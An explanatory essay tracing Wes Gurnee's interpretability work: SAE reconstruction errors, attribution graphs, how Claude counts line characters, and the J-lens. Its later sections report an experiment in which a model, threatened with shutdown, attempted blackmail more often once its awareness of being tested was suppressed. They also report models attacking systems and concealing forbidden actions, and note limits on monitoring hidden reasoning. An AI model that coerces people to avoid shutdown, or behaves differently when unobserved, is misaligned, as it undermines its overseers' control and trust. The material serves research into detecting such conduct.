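Gurnee also co-wrote two papers in 2024 about directions instead of single neurons. He, Andy Arditi and others found that refusal in the open chat models they studied depended largely on one direction. With Joshua Engels and others, he found that some features need more than one dimension. For example, Mistral and Llama models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites those circles among the results that cast doubt on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that activations are sums of a few one-dimensional features.

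Standard sparse autoencoders assume something close to that hypothesis, because each entry in their dictionary is a single direction. In early 2024, Gurnee tested how faithfully these autoencoders reproduced a model's activations.

### An SAE's error against random noise

An SAE takes an activation vector x and produces a reconstruction, SAE(x). Training minimises

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ × (total activation of the dictionary entries)

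The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second keeps the number of active entries small. Neither term depends on what the model later does with x, although the autoencoder is meant to find the variables that the model uses. In his March 2024 post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee examined how well this objective serves that purpose.

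A faithful reconstruction should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged when it replaces the original. But any change to x will alter the predictions somewhat, so Gurnee needed a comparison. His test works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record P, its probabilities for the next token.
2. Replace x with SAE(x) at one layer, run the remaining layers, and record the new probabilities, Q.
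3. Compute the KL divergence, which is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) ÷ Q(t)).
4. Measure the distance ε = ‖x − SAE(x)‖.
5. Replace x with x + εu, where u is a random direction of length 1, and compute the KL divergence again.

Both replacements lie at distance ε from x. If the SAE's errors were like random noise, they would disturb the predictions equally on average.

Gurnee ran this on two million tokens with GPT-2 small, using residual-stream SAEs trained by Joseph Bloom with 32 times as many dictionary entries as the activations have dimensions. At every layer, the reconstruction changed the predictions more than the random point did, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high and a loss increase about two to four times as large. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. He expected a smaller gap there because replacing one layer's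 output changes far less than replacing the whole residual stream.

Gurnee then tested whether shrinkage was the cause. The penalty on active entries tends to shrink reconstructions, making them shorter than the original x. When he kept the direction of x but gave it the reconstruction's length, the KL divergence was almost zero. When he stretched the reconstruction back to the original length, the divergence rose slightly. The divergence therefore comes from the error in the reconstruction's direction, not its length.

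An SAE may also repeat the same mistake at many tokens, so its errors could accumulate across a passage more than independent random errors would. Gurnee therefore changed only one token per passage, and the divergence at that token was still more than twice as high for the reconstruction as for a random error. The whole distribution had shifted, so the gap was not due to a few extreme cases. But when he compared the reconstructions of individual tokens with 500 random points each, many were about as good as the average random point and many were far worse.

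### Candidate explanations and the replies to them

"I am not sure why these errors occur," Gurnee wrote, and he listed several possibilities. One was that random noise might be a bad baseline. He imagined a space of 1,000 dimensions in which the model mostly ignores 500, so that much of any random change has little effect. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so if half of the squared distance had no effect, the divergence would be halved. If this were the whole explanation, and the SAE's errors lay entirely in the dimensions that matter, the model would have to ignore nearly four-fifths of its dimensions to produce the largest gap.

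Another possibility was that SAEs omit features that are active too often. GPT-2 small needs about 20 dimensions to represent a token's position in the text, and an SAE that must keep few entries active may leave some of them out. Related features that appear together can cause the same problem. A feature for Central Park might be active alongside features for New York City, New York State and the United States, like the nested scales that Gurnee and Tegmark had proposed for maps. Gurnee also suggested that some features might be nonlinear, that the SAEs might need more training, or that GPT-2 might be unusual.

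One commenter argued that the result was tentative evidence for SAEs. A random change is almost perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so it alters each reading only slightly, and the model may filter out such small changes. An SAE that had learned the right directions but got their strengths slightly wrong would concentrate its error on a few readings and disrupt the model more. Gurnee accepted the basic argument but thought "the story is more complicated", because it implied that the SAE reconstruction should almost always be worse than nearly all random points, and his single-token results did not show that.

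Another commenter suggested that SAEs were missing whole features. "Yup! I think something like this is probably going on," Gurnee replied, adding that the cause could be the sparsity penalty or too small a dictionary. A third suspected that the model knew little about the rare tokens in Gurnee's list of the worst cases. He answered that this was mostly an illusion, because averages over few examples are noisy, and that token frequency had almost no correlation with the gap.

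He was less certain about shrinkage. In reply to a commenter who had developed a correction for it, he acknowledged that his test covered only uniform shrinkage. The test does not rule out that an SAE suppresses some features more than others, which would change the direction of the reconstruction as well as its length.

### A fairer baseline

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether random noise was the problem. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had already tried more realistic changes, moving an activation towards one from a different text. But this also removes part of the original activation, which is damaging in itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead took two unrelated activations, x₁ and x₂, and moved an activation x in the direction x₁ − x₂. If activations are sums of features, this direction is a mixture of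 features the model uses. They also built a version of this direction from random vectors with the same overall statistics as real activations.

They reproduced Gurnee's gap when they used his baseline. With either of the new baselines, the KL divergence was generally close to the SAE's, and at layer 6 it was nearly equal, although the match varied considerably between layers. The unfair baseline thus accounts for much of the gap, and "pathological" was too strong a word for these errors.

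This is still a modest result for SAEs, because it means their errors do about as much damage as an equally large mixture of features from unrelated text. It also supports Gurnee's criticism of the training objective, since squared distance treats all changes of the same size alike, even though their effects can differ greatly depending on direction. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, also show that the size of an error does not determine its effect. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but low KL divergence. However, their individual features did not affect the output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs.

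Gurnee's result is compatible with SAE features being meaningful. His test replaced the whole activation, not individual features, and a dictionary can contain many accurate features while missing others. A commenter on his post pointed out that SAEs trained on artificial data can closely recover the known features and still reconstruct the data imperfectly.

### What the errors contain

Engels, Smith and Tegmark trained a linear map to predict the error vector, x − SAE(x), from x in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map explained about half of the error vector, which would not have been possible if the error were noise unrelated to the input. The share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs and was lower for larger ones. The size of the error was even easier to predict, and larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Gurnee had found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where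 a token with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at others.

Engels and colleagues interpret the predictable part as partly made up of features that the SAE has not yet learned, which fits the idea Gurnee had endorsed in the comments. Bigger dictionaries may not remove the unpredictable part. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew by orders of magnitude with the number of active entries fixed. New SAEs trained on it learned less interpretable features, so it may contain fewer missing features and more distortion introduced by the original SAE. It still contributed to the model's loss in proportion to its size.

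Other evidence suggests that the errors carry information about the text. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (2025) reports preliminary experiments on how Gemma 2 makes verbs agree with their subjects. Inserting the error terms from a sentence with a different subject made the other form of the verb more likely, which pure noise would not be expected to do. SAE features also fail to capture some of the structure of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that small changes to a real activation barely affect the output, but artificial activations assembled from SAE features lack this stability.

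### SAEs as practical tools

An imperfect reconstruction might not matter if the features were useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark and Nanda, tested whether they were, using a version of sparse probing. They selected SAE features by the same comparison of averages that Gurnee had used to filter neurons in 2023, and trained classifiers on up to 128 of them.

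They used 113 yes-or-no datasets and made the task harder in four ways: scarce training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training ones. Where the validation data were reliable, they tested whether a researcher who used those data to choose the best method would do better if SAE probes were an option. Under normal conditions, SAE probes were chosen on 14 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. Adding them did not help with scarce or unbalanced data either. With wrong labels or unfamiliar test examples, they compared SAE probes directly with ordinary logistic regression and again found no advantage.

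Some failures came from irrelevant features. One probe for the phrase "living room" used a feature for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe's performance on unfamiliar text, but the same change did not fix every failure. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers report that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once they built stronger baselines. They also came to doubt that reconstruction loss is a good proxy for performance on practical tasks, which is close to Gurnee's complaint about the training objective.

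At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 when detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from its training data. A probe using about 20 SAE features fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

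Smith and colleagues' experiment most relevant to Gurnee's question used a linear probe on the full SAE reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features. This probe also did significantly worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded information that the task needed. The result is weaker evidence about whether the features are real. Smith and colleagues allow that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while a linear probe combines many smaller concepts.

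The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research but did not dismiss the method. SAEs had helped them notice that formatting differences revealed which of their examples were harmful. They also expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating unexplained behaviour, where nobody yet knows what to train a probe to find. Kantamneni and his co-authors could get similar help with faulty datasets from simpler methods, so whether SAEs have an advantage there depends on which method they are compared with.

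Two papers from 2026 test whether SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same features, much as Gurnee had tested neurons. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while dictionaries from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones. Longer training makes the dictionaries more alike. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, in a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the similarity between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the random level. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off could therefore be interpreting features that another seed would not have produced.

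## Circuits, counting and a shared workspace at Anthropic, 2025–2026

Gurnee's earlier papers mostly located individual pieces of what a model stores. At Anthropic he joined a team trying to follow whole computations from input to output. In March 2025 the team published *Circuit Tracing*, which sets out a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee is listed fourth of 27 authors on *Circuit Tracing*, according to the citation in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, and second on the companion paper. Because both papers have so many authors, neither is good evidence of his own views.

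The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model arrived at one prediction on one prompt. The researchers train a dictionary of features that stands in for the model's MLP layers, then run the prompt and record which features are active. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on a later one linear. Each link in the graph is therefore the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight. The dictionary never reproduces the MLP outputs exactly, as Gurnee's 2024 test of SAEs would suggest, so the researchers add the missing part back as an "error node" at each layer and token. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so the graph shows how much of a prediction depends on unexplained activity but not where that activity came from.

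### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Much of the text that models train on, such as email archives and court rulings, is wrapped at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model needs a count of the characters in the current line, but its input is only a sequence of token numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Gurnee is the first author of the paper, which originally appeared on Anthropic's interpretability site in October 2025.

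In one example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, ending in "also called". The next word is the name of a chemical element. The model writes "tin", which would bring the line to 46 characters, but starts a new line before "aluminum", which would bring it to 51. The researchers also rewrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

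An attribution graph showed the researchers the outline of the computation. Features for the position in the current line and for the width of the previous line jointly activate features for the number of characters remaining. These combine with features for the planned next word to produce the line break. The researchers had first used only probes and patching (replacing some activations with others to see what changes) and had made little progress. In hindsight, they had been training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of current position and line width.

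Ten features track the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

The researchers then averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features lie at intervals along this curve, and interpolating between them closely reproduces all 150 points. The features resemble the reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured for places, but here the researchers found them in the activations.

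A linear probe predicts the count after the first layer with an R² of 0.985, which could misleadingly suggest that the model stores the count along one straight direction. A single direction has too little room to keep 150 counts distinct, and any linear readout along it can only rise or fall steadily, so it could not respond only to counts near 40. Giving each count its own dimension would solve both problems but require 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise between the two.

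The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. An attention head scores how well the current token matches each earlier token by taking an inner product of two vectors. Suppose, to simplify, that the count c and the width w both lie on circles, at angles cθ and wθ. The inner product of the two points is cos((w − c)θ), which is largest when the line is already full. If the head first rotates one circle by an angle δθ, the score becomes

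cos((w − c − δ)θ)

and is largest when δ characters remain. Claude's curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that twist one curve against the other in this way. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. The model keeps that estimate nearly perpendicular to its representation of the next word's length, so a single linear boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not.

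Two interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the count's subspace at one early layer, the model's loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. This test alone would be weak, because removing a subspace can also destroy unrelated features that share it. The researchers argue that sharing is less likely here, since the count is active at nearly every token. In a more precise test, they changed the count itself at the end of the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count. Making this change within the six-dimensional subspace alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

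They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they call "visual illusions". One is "@@", which marks a block of changes in the output of the software tool git. Some heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", and the model's estimate of the remaining space is wrong. This fits the proposed mechanism, since a head that measures from the wrong starting point should give the wrong distance.

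The paper argues for using features and geometry together. Features need no labels, so the researchers could use them to find which quantities to study. But features also break one curve into many pieces with many interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly removes much of this complexity and makes the comparison of count and width much easier to follow. However, it takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for a known quantity that varies smoothly, while a concept such as deception has no obvious set of coordinates.

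### Reading what a model is disposed to say

Gurnee's next major paper, the July 2026 workspace paper that introduced the J-lens, covers a much wider range of behaviour. He is one of its three core contributors, with Nicholas Sofroniew and Jack Lindsey. The paper takes its main idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with the same function in Claude models, starting from information that a model could put into words.

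Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. A small change to it alters the final layer at that token and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these effects for very small changes. The J-lens averages it:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t)

The researchers averaged the Jacobian over a thousand prompts similar to training text. On any single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how the model is using that word in the passage. Averaging keeps mainly the general tendency. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result, and apply the unembedding matrix W to score every token. The top-scoring tokens are the words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. The older logit lens skips J_ℓ and applies W directly, which works well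 in late layers but poorly in early ones.

Each vocabulary token also has its own direction, a row of W × J_ℓ. Since there are more tokens than dimensions, combinations of these directions can describe almost any activation. The J-space therefore includes only sums of a few of them, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

### From eight legs to six

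The spider example tests whether the model reasons with these directions. The prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and in its middle layers "spider" appears in the J-lens, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchange the activation's "spider" and "ant" components. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two directions and c = V⁺h gives their strengths in h (V⁺ being the pseudoinverse of V), the new activation is

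h′ = h + V × (swapped c − c)

For example, if the strengths were 5 for spider and 1 for ant, the swap would subtract four units of the spider direction, add four units of the ant direction, and leave everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answers 6.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

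The "spider" direction might already contain some "eight", in which case the swap would replace the answer rather than a step towards it. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. If the animal swap were replacing the answer, both swaps should work at the same depth, but swapping the animal took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's layers. The steps also appear in order in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 is given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 appears at the top of the J-lens first, then 42 about eight points deeper on a scale of 0 to 100, and 49 only in the last layers.

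In a stronger test, the researchers identified concepts without the J-lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply each unspoken intermediate concept to get a direction for it, then split that direction into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part held roughly 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

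The method is less reliable when the same direction has to work for many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about capital, language and continent, as expected if many circuits use one shared representation. But across 16 such functions, covering countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed most often with number words. The experiment does not show whether this is because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

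### When the character count becomes a word

The workspace paper returns to the counting task with 11 passages and three instructions. When the model only had to continue a passage, number words almost never appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-lens while the model was reading, and in one example the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Numbers appeared even more often when the model had to give only the first letter of the count. The swap then changed the answer from "F" to "S", although the model never wrote a number.

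The model represents the count in all three cases, but the count enters the J-space only when the model has to report it or use it in a further step. A monitor that relied on the J-lens would miss the count during ordinary writing, even though the count determines what the model writes.

A word's presence in the J-lens does not prove that the model is using it. While the model read Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the model was naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, or continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and replaced García Márquez with Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

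Gurnee and colleagues infer from such results that flexible tasks go through the J-space, while well-practised, or "automatic", tasks can bypass it. When they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. The researchers admit that they cannot predict which tasks will be automatic, so the term partly just means that the model can still do the task after the removal.

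The same removal made Claude's descriptions of its own experience more detached and mechanical. It had a similar effect when the model described another person waiting for bad news, so the J-space seems to support writing about experience in general. The result is therefore poor evidence about what Claude experiences. The authors distinguish access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and speech, from subjective experience, and take no position on how the two are related.

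### Replications and the single-token limit

Anthropic asked an outside reviewer for a public assessment. The reviewer was persuaded, mainly by the multi-step swaps, that models store intermediate variables that many circuits can use. In one swap that the reviewer found especially convincing, the model had to decide whether to repeat its last choice, A, or switch to B. The J-lens contained words for the right strategy before the model answered, and exchanging those words between two prompts reversed both choices. The reviewer thought of the J-space as a rough approximation to this working memory, and not necessarily the correct description of it.

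The reviewer's team also reproduced many of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to compute the average. The reproduction matters because the original experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

The reviewer was more doubtful about using the J-lens to verify a hypothesis. It can suggest what a model might have been thinking, but nobody had measured how often it is wrong. In one of the paper's safety experiments, Sonnet 4.5 is given a fictional scenario in which it discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", and also "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts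 rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They concluded that the model's awareness of the test had been suppressing some bad behaviour. But removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and what it writes affects what it does next, so the experiment does not fully separate a change in the model's thinking from a change in what it writes.

An attempt to use the J-lens on GPT-2 failed. The older logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose, and computing it from more text did not help. The experiment scored predictions of text, whereas the workspace paper's central evidence concerns intermediate steps that the model never writes, so it did not directly test the paper's main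 result. GPT-2 may do little reasoning of that kind, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on it. The failure is better evidence that the method does not work on small, old models, a question the paper leaves open.

The most basic limitation of the J-lens is that it has one direction per token, so it can name only concepts that fit into a single token. It shows "prompt injection", a term for hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads, as two separate words that a person has to put together. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. The reviewer's team saw a hint of what might be missing when it applied the J-lens to Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. On ambiguous sentences, the J-lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean", and weakening them seemed to make the model worse at working out the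 context. An English vocabulary has no single token for that phrase, so the J-lens could not name the same concept in a model with only English tokens.

Later versions address the noise more than the vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "J++ lens" that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. They report that it reveals intermediate steps more reliably than the original, but present the work as preliminary.

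### Gurnee's views and the team's change of direction

In 2023 Gurnee was optimistic about how far interpretability could go. His later statements come from joint papers, and it is hard to tell which judgments in them are his. The counting paper is optimistic about the details. It describes the mechanism as strikingly clean and suggests that tasks which come naturally to a model may be the best places to look for general principles. But it also says that more complex concepts will probably need tools that do not yet exist. The workspace paper's hopes are more practical. It recommends the J-lens as a way to flag transcripts for review that takes few resources, but does not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misaligned model. A harmful habit could become as automatic as line breaking and leave no trace in the J-space.

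The team's stated aims have since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text were making progress.

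Lindsey also gives reasons largely unrelated to the older programme's difficulties. Models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating, including attacking real computer systems and trying to conceal forbidden actions. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker safeguard, because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Gurnee's 2026 work on the J-lens already fits these priorities, because it aims to find reasoning that a model does not write down. The detailed reconstruction in the counting paper belongs more to the older programme.
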